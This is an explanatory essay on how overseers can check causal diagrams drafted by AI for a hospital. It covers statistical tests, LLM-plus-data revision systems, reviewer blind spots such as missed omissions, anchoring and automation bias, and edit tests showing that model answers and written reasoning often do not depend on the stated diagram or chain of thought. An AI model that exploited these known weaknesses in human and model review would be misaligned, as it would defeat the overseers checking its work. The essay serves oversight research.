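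If r_AC is 0.3, the numerator is zero, as the diagram predicts. If the hospital's records gave 0.45 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.15 / 0.69, or about 0.22. The diagram would be missing something, perhaps a second route from dose to dizziness or an unlisted cause of both.

The hospital needs enough patients to notice the error. A partial correlation of 0.22 is just large enough to reject the diagram at the usual 5% level with 100 patients, but not with 50, so the wrong diagram would pass in the smaller sample.

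Larger diagrams make many such predictions. *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time* checks each one with a regression and reports a 95% interval for the association, which should be zero if the diagram is right. *Bidirectional Associations Between Blood Glucose and Blood Pressure* derives 51 independencies from its diagram and tests them with partial correlations. Even a correct diagram would fail two or three of 51 tests on average at the 5% level, so a single failure means little. The number and size of the failures matter more, as does whether they involve the same few variables.

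### Diagrams that make the same predictions

The chain from dose to dizziness is not the only diagram that fits those correlations. The table shows what four diagrams predict when B has a correlation of 0.6 with A and 0.5 with C.

| Diagram | Correlation of A and C | After adjusting for B |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C (chain) | 0.30 | 0 |
| A ← B ← C (reversed chain) | 0.30 | 0 |
| A ← B → C (common cause) | 0.30 | 0 |
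| A → B ← C (collider) | 0 | −0.43 |

Data can rule out the collider, but no amount of observational data can distinguish the other three. They imply the same independencies, which makes them Markov equivalent. The difference between them matters for advice, because lowering A would reduce C in the first diagram but have no effect on C in the second and third.

Other knowledge can sometimes rule out diagrams that the data can't. If nurses gave the dose before anyone's blood pressure fell, the arrow runs from A to B, and only the chain remains. Similarly, the hospital can settle the direction of the arrow between treatment and severity by checking when staff scored severity. But often no such fact is available. Padh, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong And Here's How To Deal With It* that experts and search algorithms may both be unable to propose a single diagram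 with high confidence.

### Why hidden severity passes every test

Neither the two-node diagram, treatment → death, nor the hospital's version with age implies any independence that data could contradict, because every pair of nodes in each diagram is connected. The hospital could therefore truthfully report that neither diagram had failed a test and still be wrong by 18 percentage points.

A hidden confounder can make a diagram with missing arrows fail a test. Suppose the AI had drawn treatment → blood pressure → death, with no direct arrow from treatment to death. The diagram would fail because severity, the hidden confounder, would keep treatment and death associated even among patients with the same blood pressure. But the obvious repair is to add the direct arrow. The diagram would then have no missing arrows and so no predictions to test, and anyone relying on it would still blame the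 treatment for deaths that severity caused.

### Letting data correct a draft

Several research teams have built systems that use data to revise a language model's draft. The systems differ mainly in how they handle conflicts between the model and the data.

*CausalFusion*, by Casadei, Bhaduri and colleagues, describes a system built at Amazon in which the model makes the final decision about the diagram. The model drafts a diagram, and a program lists the independencies that the data contradict and the arrows that the data don't seem to need. The program also shuffles the variables' positions in the diagram to see whether random versions do as well. The model reads the results, revises the diagram and states its confidence, for up to five rounds. The researchers tested the system on data about overloaded delivery stations, for which Amazon's experts had drawn a reference graph, and on data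 from a simulated online shop. The table gives the structural Hamming distance, which is the number of arrow errors.

| Data | Model | First draft | Final graph | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery stations | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Delivery stations | Nova Pro | 6 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Delivery stations | Nova Premier | 11 | 17 | 1.00 |
| Online shop | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 7 | 0.80 |
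| Online shop | Nova Pro | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Online shop | Nova Premier | 5 | 18 | 0.95 |

Most of the drafts already had far fewer errors than the 15 to 25 made by purely statistical algorithms. The tests then improved Nova Pro's graphs a little but made Nova Premier's far worse. Casadei and colleagues found that Nova Premier put much more weight on passing the tests than the other models did. It was also very consistent, producing about two different graphs in 20 runs, so an overseer could not have spotted the problem from its confidence or its consistency.

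Comparing a draft with shuffled diagrams is a lenient test. In one logged round, the data contradicted 68.2% of a draft's predicted independencies, yet the draft scored 0.050 on this comparison, right at the pass mark. The researchers warn the model that a diagram can beat random ones and still be unreliable.

The system in *CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from either a language model's graph or an algorithm's, whichever has the better statistical score. The model then proposes adding, deleting or reversing one arrow at a time. The program accepts a change only if it improves the score, which rewards fit to the data and penalises extra arrows. On Alarm, the 37-variable patient-monitoring network, the graph that Qwen3-32B drew alone had 61.8 errors on average. The full system cut this to 17.8 when an algorithm called AVICI supplied the other candidate for the starting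 graph.

The hospital shouldn't expect the same improvement. All four test networks are public, so the model may have seen them in training. The simulated data also included experiments on every variable, which can distinguish Markov equivalent diagrams. With ordinary hospital records, reversing an arrow may produce an equivalent diagram with the same score, so the program would reject the reversal even if it was correct.

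*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (February 2026) describes a method that resolves conflicts between claims about a diagram. A language model reads the variables' names and descriptions five times and lists arrows that must or must not exist. The program that builds the diagram keeps only the claims on which all five runs agree. It also tests the data for independencies. If no single diagram fits all the test results, it drops the least credible ones until a diagram fits the rest. For example, if education and race both affect occupation, they should become associated once the analyst adjusts for occupation. A test that found no such association would conflict with other results, and the program could discard it.

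The model's claims can set the direction of an arrow but can't connect two variables that the initial tests have separated. On 54 new graphs, the claims raised average F1 from 0.67 to 0.81 with five variables, but only from 0.63 to 0.65 with fifteen. When the claims were poor and the test results good, F1 fell by 0.122 on average, because the program treats a surviving claim as a fact and discards test results that conflict with it. An auditor would usually want it to keep the test results and discard the conflicting claims. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safer arrangement in which an expert's or model's guesses influence only the order of the tests. With enough data, the procedure still reaches the right answer when the guesses are bad.

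Statisticians had worked on the same problem with human experts. *Causal diagrams, expert opinion and structure learning* (Oates, Kasza and colleagues, 2016) describes a method called "vetting", which keeps every arrow the expert drew and uses data only to add more. This can repair a diagram that lacks some arrows, but not one with an arrow pointing the wrong way. The team applied it to records of 9,000 Australian men to estimate how a waist of at least 102 cm affects the risk of death. The odds ratio was 2.08 without adjustment, 1.53 with the expert's diagram and 1.51 with the vetted one. The added arrows barely changed the estimate, but that doesn't prove the expert right, because nobody knows the true effect.

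Vetting could not improve the hospital's diagram, which already connects every pair of nodes. Oates and colleagues assume that the diagram includes all the necessary variables, and the February 2026 method assumes no hidden confounders. The language-model systems can even block the right answer. A logged CausalFusion prompt forbids new variables, and CauScientist rejects any change that mentions a variable outside the dataset. If the model proposed severity, CauScientist would record the rejection in a list of errors but erase the list after the next successful change. A designer could easily save these rejected variables for a doctor to read.

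### A novice with search algorithms

An overseer might use an algorithm instead of a language model to find the diagram in the data. Gururaghavendran and Murray, in *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?*, tested how well this works for a novice. They used the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project, where taking the pills should have had almost no effect on deaths.

The researchers ran four common algorithms on 39 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial. They varied the threshold for statistical significance from 0.001 to 0.20 and ran the algorithms with and without information about which groups of variables came first. The 17 combinations produced 15 different adjustment sets. Combining the graphs from repeated runs on resampled data often created loops, so the researchers improvised by adjusting for every variable that appeared as a possible cause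 of pill-taking or death in at least one run.

Adjusting for the starting values alone removed about 36% of the bias, much as in earlier analyses. When Gururaghavendran and Murray also used values from later in the trial, the algorithms' adjustment sets left more bias than the experts' set. Only about half of the analyses were compatible with the known answer of no effect. In an ordinary study, where the answer is unknown, a novice couldn't tell which analyses to believe. Gururaghavendran and Murray advise people who don't know these algorithms in detail to use them only with an expert's help.

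Algorithms have done better with more guidance. *Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms* reports graphs of Alzheimer's disease that nearly matched a reference graph drawn from the literature. The best results came from combining data that followed patients over time with as much prior knowledge as possible. A hospital would still need people who understood the disease to supply that knowledge.

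### Negative controls

A hidden confounder may produce an association where no causal effect is possible. A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can't affect, or an exposure that can't affect the outcome, chosen because the suspected confounders would influence it too. The placebo in the Coronary Drug Project works as a negative control exposure, because the pills couldn't have caused the large gap in deaths.

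The hospital could compare the groups on something that happened before treatment began, such as needing oxygen on arrival. Suppose 30% of severe patients and 5% of mild patients needed it. In the earlier example, the treated group had 400 severe and 100 mild patients, so 125 of the 500 (25%) would have needed oxygen. The untreated group had the reverse mix, so 50 of 500 (10%) would have. The treatment can't have caused a 15-point difference that existed before anyone received it. The hospital would know that the groups were not comparable even if nobody had recorded severity.

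The negative control makes a previously untestable diagram testable by adding a node and specifying that one arrow is absent. Someone still has to think of a suitable control, which takes the same knowledge of the ward as thinking of severity. The 15-point difference also doesn't measure the error in the death rates, which was 18 points. Even if the two groups had needed oxygen equally often, a confounder unrelated to breathing could still have biased the comparison.

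### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis assumes that a confounder is missing and calculates how strong it would have to be to explain away the result. One such measure is the E-value, which was 3.67 for the hospital's false finding. If a confounder's association with either the treatment or the outcome is weaker than the E-value, it can explain away the result only if its association with the other is stronger. For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst calculates the E-value from the ratio's inverse.

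A large E-value doesn't mean that a result is causal. *The Enigma of Placebo Adherence and Health Outcomes* reports that patients who took their placebos reliably in three other heart trials had death rates 46% to 76% lower than those who didn't. If the 46% reduction is treated as a risk ratio of 0.54, whose inverse is 1.85, the E-value is 1.85 + √(1.85 × 0.85), or about 3.1. The 76% reduction gives about 7.8. Many reviewers would doubt that any confounder could be that strong, yet the pills were inactive. Several differences between the patients may have combined, and some patients may have stopped taking their pills because they were dying.

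The March 2026 test of four language models found that they can do the arithmetic, but their judgments about what an E-value means were less consistent. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, ChatGPT and Gemini concluded that hidden confounding could "possibly" explain a finding about back pain with an E-value of 1.32, but called it "highly likely" for a finding about an Alzheimer's drug with almost the same E-value. The difference may be reasonable, because an E-value doesn't show which confounders a study had already measured. The smoking study had dismissed confounding for all three of its results, with E-values from 1.83 to 3.69, while ChatGPT and Claude called confounding "unlikely" only for the result with the largest E-value.

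The models' suggestions may be more useful to the hospital than their verdicts. When asked for three unmeasured confounders in the Alzheimer's study, which compared patients on different drugs, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini all included disease severity. ChatGPT suggested diet, sleep and stress. A hospital that asked several models would probably have had severity on its list, and could then have asked the ward's doctors how much it influenced their prescribing.

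### When there are no data

Many of the plans an overseer would most want to check have no records to test against, such as a new treatment or an untried policy. In those cases, none of the tests above can be run on the whole diagram. Evidence from elsewhere may support individual arrows, but the hospital would have to judge whether its own patients and doctors are similar enough to those studied. A simulation built from the diagram can reveal unexpected consequences, but it can't show that the diagram has left something out.

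An experiment can supply the missing data, and rival diagrams can help people choose which one to run. *Experiment Selection in Meta-Analytic Piecemeal Causal Discovery* describes algorithms that search for the experiment most likely to separate the causal structures that are still possible, while people weigh its cost and feasibility. At the hospital, a simple choice is to assign the treatment at random. The diagram without severity implies that the two groups would then have death rates of 34% and 16%, while the one with severity implies 25% in both. A trial with about 90 patients in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real 18-point difference.

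Some actions can't be tried on 180 people first. The overseer can still require the AI to predict what it will see soon after the action begins, and stop the action if the prediction is wrong. This helps only if the early signs appear before the harm is done and the action can be reversed. Otherwise, reviewers have to find the diagram's mistakes from what they already know.

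## Can human reviewers find the mistakes in a drafted diagram?

It is easier to judge an arrow on the page than to notice a missing variable. A ward doctor who sees an arrow from age to treatment has a specific claim to accept or reject. But the hospital's diagram omits severity, so she has to think of that herself. Experiments from the 1970s suggest that people don't allow enough for what a diagram leaves out, even when they probably know the missing items well.

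### Why a car won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe experiments they had published two years earlier. They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that wouldn't start. The full tree had six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw one with three of the six main branches removed.

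People who allowed fully for the removed branches would have added those branches' shares to "other". The table compares the resulting share for "other", calculated from the answers of people who saw the full tree, with the actual answers from people who saw the pruned tree.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
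| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The middle row is the most worrying for the hospital. Students with the full tree blamed the battery for 26.4% of failures, more than any other branch. Students whose tree lacked the battery attributed only 22.7% to all unlisted causes combined, although most of them presumably knew that car batteries go flat, and the instructions had warned them that the listed categories probably didn't cover everything. A node marked "unknown causes" in a causal diagram is a similar warning, and readers may discount it just as easily.

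In a second study, people who saw a tree with missing branches also judged starting failures in general to be less likely. If an AI's diagram shows only some of the ways its plan might fail, reviewers may likewise underestimate both the risk from the missing ones and the total risk.

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But the mechanics did a little better than that description suggests, moving about 41% of the missing branches' share into "other", compared with about 16% for students who saw the same tree. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully. A cardiologist should therefore be better than a layperson at allowing for what a diagram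 omits, but not good enough to make other checks unnecessary.

These participants estimated percentages, and nobody asked them to name what was missing. A direct question might have produced better results, depending on why people go wrong. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations. Causes that aren't on the page may be harder to recall (availability), in which case reviewers could list causes before they see the draft. People may file a missing cause under one of the remaining labels (ambiguity), in which case the draft could define its nodes more precisely. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility), in which case the hospital could show reviewers examples of the model's past omissions.

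A reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for any of these. Slovic and colleagues also had people pick the more common of two causes of death and give the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time.

### When a correct diagram hurts a decision

Reviewers have to combine a diagram with what they already believe, and this can go wrong even when the diagram is sound. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) recruited people online to answer everyday questions with and without a causal diagram. One question was what a new college student should do to avoid gaining weight: take a walk every weekend, eat a healthy diet, spend less time with friends or watch less television. The researchers counted diet as correct because it affects weight most directly. Another question was about a man with type 2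 diabetes meeting friends at a fast-food restaurant, and the best answer combined a salad with a bike ride.

| Question and participants | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Weight, repeated with new people | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Diabetes, people without the disease | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, repeated with new people | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |

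A short text with the same causal information also lowered scores on the weight question, to 82.7%, so the drawing itself wasn't the problem. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people familiar with a subject have trouble fitting new causal information into what they already understand about it.

The repeat experiment also found opposite effects on the two questions, but the questions differed in more than familiarity. For example, the diabetes diagram was simpler. Comparing people with and without diabetes directly provides only weak evidence, because only 23 participants in the last row had the disease and the drop in their score could easily be due to chance. A further experiment suggested that familiarity, rather than actual knowledge, might be responsible, so it is hard to know whether a trained doctor would react like someone who has only tried to lose weight.

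The diagrams also changed how confident people felt. On the weight question, the share who were very confident in their answer fell from 82.6% to 69.5%. On the diabetes question, it rose from 41.7% to 68.8% among people without diabetes. These diagrams reflected standard health advice, and nobody had to look for mistakes in them. But a newcomer might well become just as confident after seeing a wrong diagram. If so, the staff who gain most from correct diagrams would also be the least able to find mistakes.

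Simpler diagrams may help people make better decisions. Two members of the same team later studied choices such as buying a house and found that narrowly targeted causal information improved decisions, while extra information made them worse. Highlighting the relevant paths in a complex diagram worked about as well as showing those paths alone. Highlighting seems better for an audit, because deleting variables to simplify a diagram creates the kind of omissions that reviewers are supposed to find. The hospital's managers could read a highlighted version while its doctors checked the whole diagram.

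### CausalChat

In *CausalChat*, Zhang, Kota and colleagues (2025) tested a system that lets people revise a diagram with GPT-4's help. The user picks two variables, A and B, and the system asks GPT-4 ten versions of the causal question, such as whether a higher level of A causes a lower level of B. It asks each version ten times, keeps the most common rating and displays the ratings as bars. The system also suggests possible confounders and mediators and gives a reason for each.

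Three public health experts used the system on a diagram of opioid deaths that had two arrows without a direction and one pointing the wrong way. All three completed the task and praised the system warmly. One said that it presented "all potential confounders", although nobody had measured how complete its lists were. She also wanted a disclaimer that the system might omit arrows or point them the wrong way. She and another expert had doubts about GPT-4's reliability, and the paper warns that users may take the output as the ultimate truth. The fault-tree results suggest that a disclaimer would do little to prevent automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

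The measured results come from six university students with no expertise in epidemiology. Each had to resolve nine undirected links among five variables related to life expectancy. They used a statistical score for three links, GPT-4's written answers for another three and the charts for the last three.

| Help available | Links resolved wrongly | Confounders added | Mediators added | Average confidence |
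|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical score | 5 of 18 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4's text | 7 of 18 | 4 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Charts and short reasons | 1 of 18 | 7 | 5 | 4.2 |

The students did well with the charts, especially since they had probably left the hardest links until last. But they all used the three kinds of help in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. With GPT-4's text, the students became more confident but made slightly more mistakes than before. They said the long answers were tedious to read, and the charts cut the average time per link from 3.3 minutes to 0.9.

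Zhang and colleagues judged that all the confounders the students added with GPT-4's help were valid. They didn't start from a list of confounders the students should have found, so the seven in the last row could be most of them or only a few. The links that needed attention were also already marked, whereas the mistakes in a drafted diagram look like the rest of it. Measuring how well people catch omissions would have required removing an important variable from a finished diagram and counting how many reviewers put it back, which neither Zhang's team nor Zheng's did.

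### Can a second model review the first?

A second language model is a cheap reviewer, but it helps only if it catches the first one's mistakes. Slovic and colleagues list "common-mode failures", in which one event disables several supposedly independent safety systems, among the dangers that experts overlook. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables that controlled the safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Similarly, two models trained on much the same text could make the same mistake. GPT-4o and o1, for example, both left race out of every diagram they drew for the statin study.

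Models don't always omit the same things, however. In the multiple sclerosis test, merging the two models' answers would have added at least 13 of the official confounders to Gemini 3's list, but no more than three to Claude Opus 4.5's. The merged list would also have included both models' doubtful suggestions, which a doctor would have had to sort through.

More direct evidence exists on how well models judge bias in published studies. ROBINS-I is a tool for rating the risk of bias, including confounding, in studies without random assignment. In 2026, Wang, Murad and Rajjo had Claude, Gemini and GPT each apply it twice to 171 studies on which two teams of human reviewers had already agreed. Claude gave the same rating both times in 79.5% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the type of bias, but its agreement with the humans ranged from 14.4% to 68.5%. On the overall rating, Gemini agreed with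 the humans 40.0% of the time and GPT 23.0%. These figures overstate the models' agreement with the humans, because the comparison left out any study a model had rated differently the second time. Wang and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models can't do this task reliably.

Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*. They found moderate but uneven agreement between the models and human reviewers, and think that models may be accurate enough to serve as a second reviewer under human oversight. Their models did best on conflicts of interest, which papers usually declare, and worst on selection bias, which a reviewer often can't notice without thinking about people who aren't in the data. That pattern is discouraging for diagrams. The models also tended to be stricter than the humans, so a model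 reviewing a diagram might raise many false alarms.

Human reviewers can also miss the same things a model misses, because both learn from what other people choose to write about. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers that printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The public's estimates of how often each cause killed people closely matched the newspapers' coverage, even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates. The coverage may have reflected the public's interests as well as shaped them. Either way, a reviewer who knows a subject only from reading about it is a weaker check on a language model than one with first-hand experience of it.

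### Comparing ways to review a draft

A hospital could have reviewers list causes before seeing the draft, compare several independent drafts, or question each missing arrow. None of the experiments above compared these procedures, so the case for each rests partly on reasoning.

A doctor who lists the causes herself before seeing a drafted diagram can compare the draft with her own list. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to start from a given answer and adjust it too little. Tversky and Kahneman used anchoring to explain why people's estimates are too precise. When people give a range they are 98% sure contains an unknown number, the number falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time, instead of 2%. Those experiments concerned numbers, but a drafted diagram could plausibly anchor a reviewer too.

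The doctor's list will contain only what she can recall. Students in the CausalChat study added no confounders until they had GPT-4's suggestions, so a model's ideas shouldn't be withheld altogether. The doctor could write her own list first, then see the draft along with a second model's suggestions. The second model should also work without seeing the draft, starting from the treatment and looking for its causes.

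Independent drafts help when different people notice different things. If each of three doctors has an independent 50% chance of thinking of severity, at least one will think of it 87.5% of the time. Doctors who work together probably overlook some of the same things, so the real figure would be lower, and a nurse or pharmacist might add more than a third doctor. The group should discuss every variable on any list, because a majority vote could discard one that only one person listed. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system by Yen and colleagues that was meant to expose blind spots by having people draw their own causal diagrams and then look at their peers' diagrams.

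Questioning the missing arrows takes longer. A typical published diagram has 37 of them, so at the students' speeds of 0.9 to 3.3 minutes per link, a review would take between half an hour and two hours. This review would find nothing wrong with the hospital's original diagram, which has no missing arrows. For that diagram, the reviewer would need to ask what else might affect both nodes in each pair, a check that DAGWOOD includes.

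| Procedure | Mistakes it is best suited to find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List causes before seeing the draft | Missing variables | Limited to what the reviewer can recall |
| Compare independent drafts | Missing variables and disputed arrows | Reviewers may share a blind spot |
| Question each missing arrow | Wrongly omitted effects | Slow, and can't reveal an unlisted variable |
| Ask what else affects each pair | Missing confounders | The number of pairs grows quickly |

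The hospital could measure how well its reviewers find mistakes by planting some in diagrams that its experts had already checked. It would remove a confounder from some diagrams, reverse an arrow in others and leave the rest unchanged. Reviewers would know that some diagrams contained planted mistakes, but not which ones. The test would need a fair number of reviews to give a precise estimate. If reviewers restored the missing confounder in 8 of 20 cases, the 95% interval for their true success rate would run from about 22% to 61%. If they restored it in 40 of 100, the interval would run from about 31% to 50%.

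The success rate would show how much reassurance a clean review provides. Suppose 30% of the AI's drafts lack an important confounder, and reviewers notice 40% of these omissions and raise no false alarms. About 20% of the drafts that pass review will still lack an important confounder.

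## Does the diagram show what the model's answer depends on?

A diagram can be correct even when the advice that comes with it doesn't depend on it. The hospital's AI might place severity correctly because medical papers often mention it, then advise against the treatment only because more treated patients died. The ward doctor would approve the diagram even though the advice was wrong by 18 points.

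It is easy to confuse a diagram of the world, a diagram of the model's inference, and the model's computation. A diagram of the world describes patients and their care, for example by showing that doctors are more likely to treat severe cases. A diagram of the model's inference describes how the model reaches its conclusions, for example by showing that a mention of severity makes it less likely to blame the treatment for a bad outcome. The computation is the long series of arithmetic operations that turned the hospital's question into an answer, and no diagram small enough to read could show all of it. A model can draw an accurate diagram of the world without using it to reach its answer. An accurate diagram of its inference can also show that it reasons badly.

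### Two ways to connect a diagram to an answer

In the simpler design, the model answers the question and supplies a diagram. The answer and the diagram may agree only because the model has learned what kind of diagram usually goes with that answer. In the other design, the model drafts a diagram and a separate program computes the answer from it. The hospital's program would identify the adjustment set from the diagram, compare treated and untreated patients of equal severity, and report the difference in deaths. If the doctor corrected an arrow, the program would use the corrected diagram.

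The diagram then determines the answer by construction, but only if the model can't affect the answer in any other way. In Causal-Audit it can, because the model can overrule a graph that has low confidence. The hospital system in *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* also allows this, though less obviously. It drafts a diagram of the events in each patient's stay, then simulates the stay to estimate how many hours a new procedure would save. The hospital has no records of a procedure it has never tried, so the language model also supplies new timings for the events that the procedure directly affects. An auditor who checked only the diagram's arrows would miss these timings.

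Five members of the project's team corrected the model's diagrams for 24 pairings of a patient and a proposed procedure, and the program recalculated its estimates. In 19 of the 24, the estimate stayed exactly the same. This could happen even if the program used the diagrams, because the reviewers had accepted more than 90% of the arrows they checked, and an event in these diagrams happens only after the latest of its causes, so deleting an earlier cause may change nothing. An unchanged estimate suggests a problem only if the correction should have changed it.

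### The edit test

An overseer can test whether an answer depends on a diagram by editing the diagram, keeping everything else the same and asking for the answer again. For the 1,000 patients of the same age for whom the treatment does nothing, the overseer could start with a diagram that correctly shows severity as a cause of both treatment and death.

| Edit | Effect on the death rate that the edited diagram implies |
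|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Delete severity → treatment | +18 points |
| Reverse severity → treatment | +18 points |
| Add an unrecorded cause of both treatment and death | No figure available from these records |
| Add blood pressure between treatment and death | 0 |
| List the arrows in a different order | 0 |

Deleting or reversing the arrow takes severity out of the adjustment set, so the false harm returns.

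An AI that ignored the diagram and compared the raw death rates would answer +18 every time, which matches two of the six rows. One that remembered from a textbook that the treatment was harmless would answer zero every time and match three. The overseer therefore needs several edits that imply different answers. The overseer also needs the last two rows, because an AI that changes its answer after any edit isn't following the diagram either.

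### What models do when someone edits their work

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in this way. In each of its four tasks, a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into an answer, so every edit to the structure has one correct result. In one task, the model marks a student's chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items and then gives a grade. If the researchers flip an item, the grade should change by a known amount.

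They measured how often the answer matched the structure before the edit, and how often it matched both before and after. On three of the tasks, the second figure was lower by roughly 20 percentage points on average. On the fourth, it was only about 7 points lower, but the answers matched the unedited structure less than a third of the time.

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest drop. It had to predict the output of short computer programs, writing down each variable's value as it went. Its answer matched these notes in 74% of cases before the edit, but it matched them both before and after the edit in only 16%. It could probably work out the output from the code, so it had little need for the notes. On the chemistry task, where the grade had to come from the list, larger models generally followed the edits better than small ones. A more capable AI may therefore depend less on its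 diagram when it can reach an answer without one.

The models also followed edits that introduced an error more reliably than edits that corrected one. That is discouraging for the ward doctor, who edits to correct errors. But Somov and colleagues could correct the model only where it had made a mistake, and those cases were probably harder.

Firmer instructions helped little. When the prompt described the structure as the ultimate truth, Qwen-3 8B's score for matching the structure both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% on the chemistry task but fell from 31% to 21% on a fact-checking task. Handing the final step to a program worked much better, shrinking the gap to less than 3 points in most cases. Some small models still failed because they had to copy the edited structure into the program themselves and made mistakes. The hospital can avoid this by having ordinary software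 pass the doctor's diagram to the program.

In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) tested models on cause-and-effect puzzles using causal diagrams, which the earlier tasks did not use. Each puzzle lists which of a few lettered variables are correlated and which are independent, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. Several diagrams may fit the same list, in which case they are called Markov equivalent, and the claim has to hold in all of them. The model first writes a summary graph, called a CPDAG, with an arrow where the direction is the same in every possible diagram and a plain line where it varies. It then uses the graph to judge the claim.

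This raised Qwen3.5-27B's average F1 score over three runs to 86.5, from 77.5 when the same model was given detailed instructions and answered directly. Writing the analysis out as prose first didn't help. In a single run, the model scored 67.6 that way, 73.0 answering directly and 86.4 with the graph.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the correct graph with a different valid one that implied the opposite answer. The model switched to the new answer in 90.1% of 192 cases when it could see only the graph and the claim, but in 28.1% when it could also see the original puzzle. Just reordering the graph's contents changed 1.0% of answers without the puzzle and 3.1% with it. The model could reasonably keep its answer when the new graph contradicted the puzzle. But the result shows how much a model can rely on the evidence instead of the graph. If the hospital wants the diagram to determine the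 answer, the model that reads the diagram shouldn't also see the records.

Most of the remaining mistakes came from building the graph. On 128 puzzles, correct graphs raised accuracy from 93.0% to 96.9%, and the whole gain came from six puzzles where the model had produced no usable graph. Building the diagram would probably be even harder for the hospital, because each puzzle contains all the facts needed to draw its graph, while the hospital's records may not mention severity.

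A model's answer can also depend on familiar variable names. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) took questions that state the causal relationships and probabilities, and replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂. The correct answers stayed the same, but the average accuracy of five small models on questions about interventions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. In nine larger models, accuracy fell by an average of 6.7 points. Accuracy barely changed when the original names were already nonsense words, which suggests that the models had been using what they knew about subjects such as smoking and cancer. In the main test, the models had to answer yes or no immediately, and they might have relied less on the names if they had reasoned first.

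The hospital could use this method by hiding the names from the model that reads the diagram. The model that drafts the diagram would still need to see them, because it couldn't use medical knowledge without them.

### Does the written reasoning matter?

An AI could also explain in prose how it got from the diagram to its advice. Researchers have studied such reasoning more than diagrams, and the results depend heavily on the task.

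In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) inverted the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o and let the agent continue from there. For example, if the agent had begun by accepting that humans cause global warming, it now had to begin by denying it. A second model judged that the final answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of scientific ones and 20% of mathematical ones.

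These percentages should be read with caution. The paper describes 500 questions but later an audit of 30 reasoning traces, which are too few to produce all three figures. The agent also wrote new steps after the inverted one, and often noticed the contradiction and returned to its usual view. In those cases the answer may have depended heavily on the later reasoning, even though the inverted step didn't change it.

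Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, report a similar pattern from a much larger test. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning and had it continue from there. The corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. They found the same trend in a second model and a weaker trend in a model trained specifically to reason.

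When the answer stayed right, it was hard to tell whether the model had ignored the error or corrected it. The share of these cases in which the error was labelled as silently ignored ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that did the labelling. The figures for wrong answers didn't depend on those instructions, so they are more trustworthy. Jia and Mu also stress that they measured how far the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation inside the model.

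In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained small programs called probes to predict each model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer long before another language model could find it in the text, which still read as if the model were deciding. On graduate-level science questions, predictions from the probes and from the text improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1, so the written reasoning there seems to have helped produce the answer.

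If diagrams are like prose in this respect, the hospital should be most suspicious of a diagram about a well-known drug, because the AI probably already has an answer and may add the diagram afterwards. A diagram of an unfamiliar local problem is more likely to affect the answer, but the model also has less knowledge of such problems.

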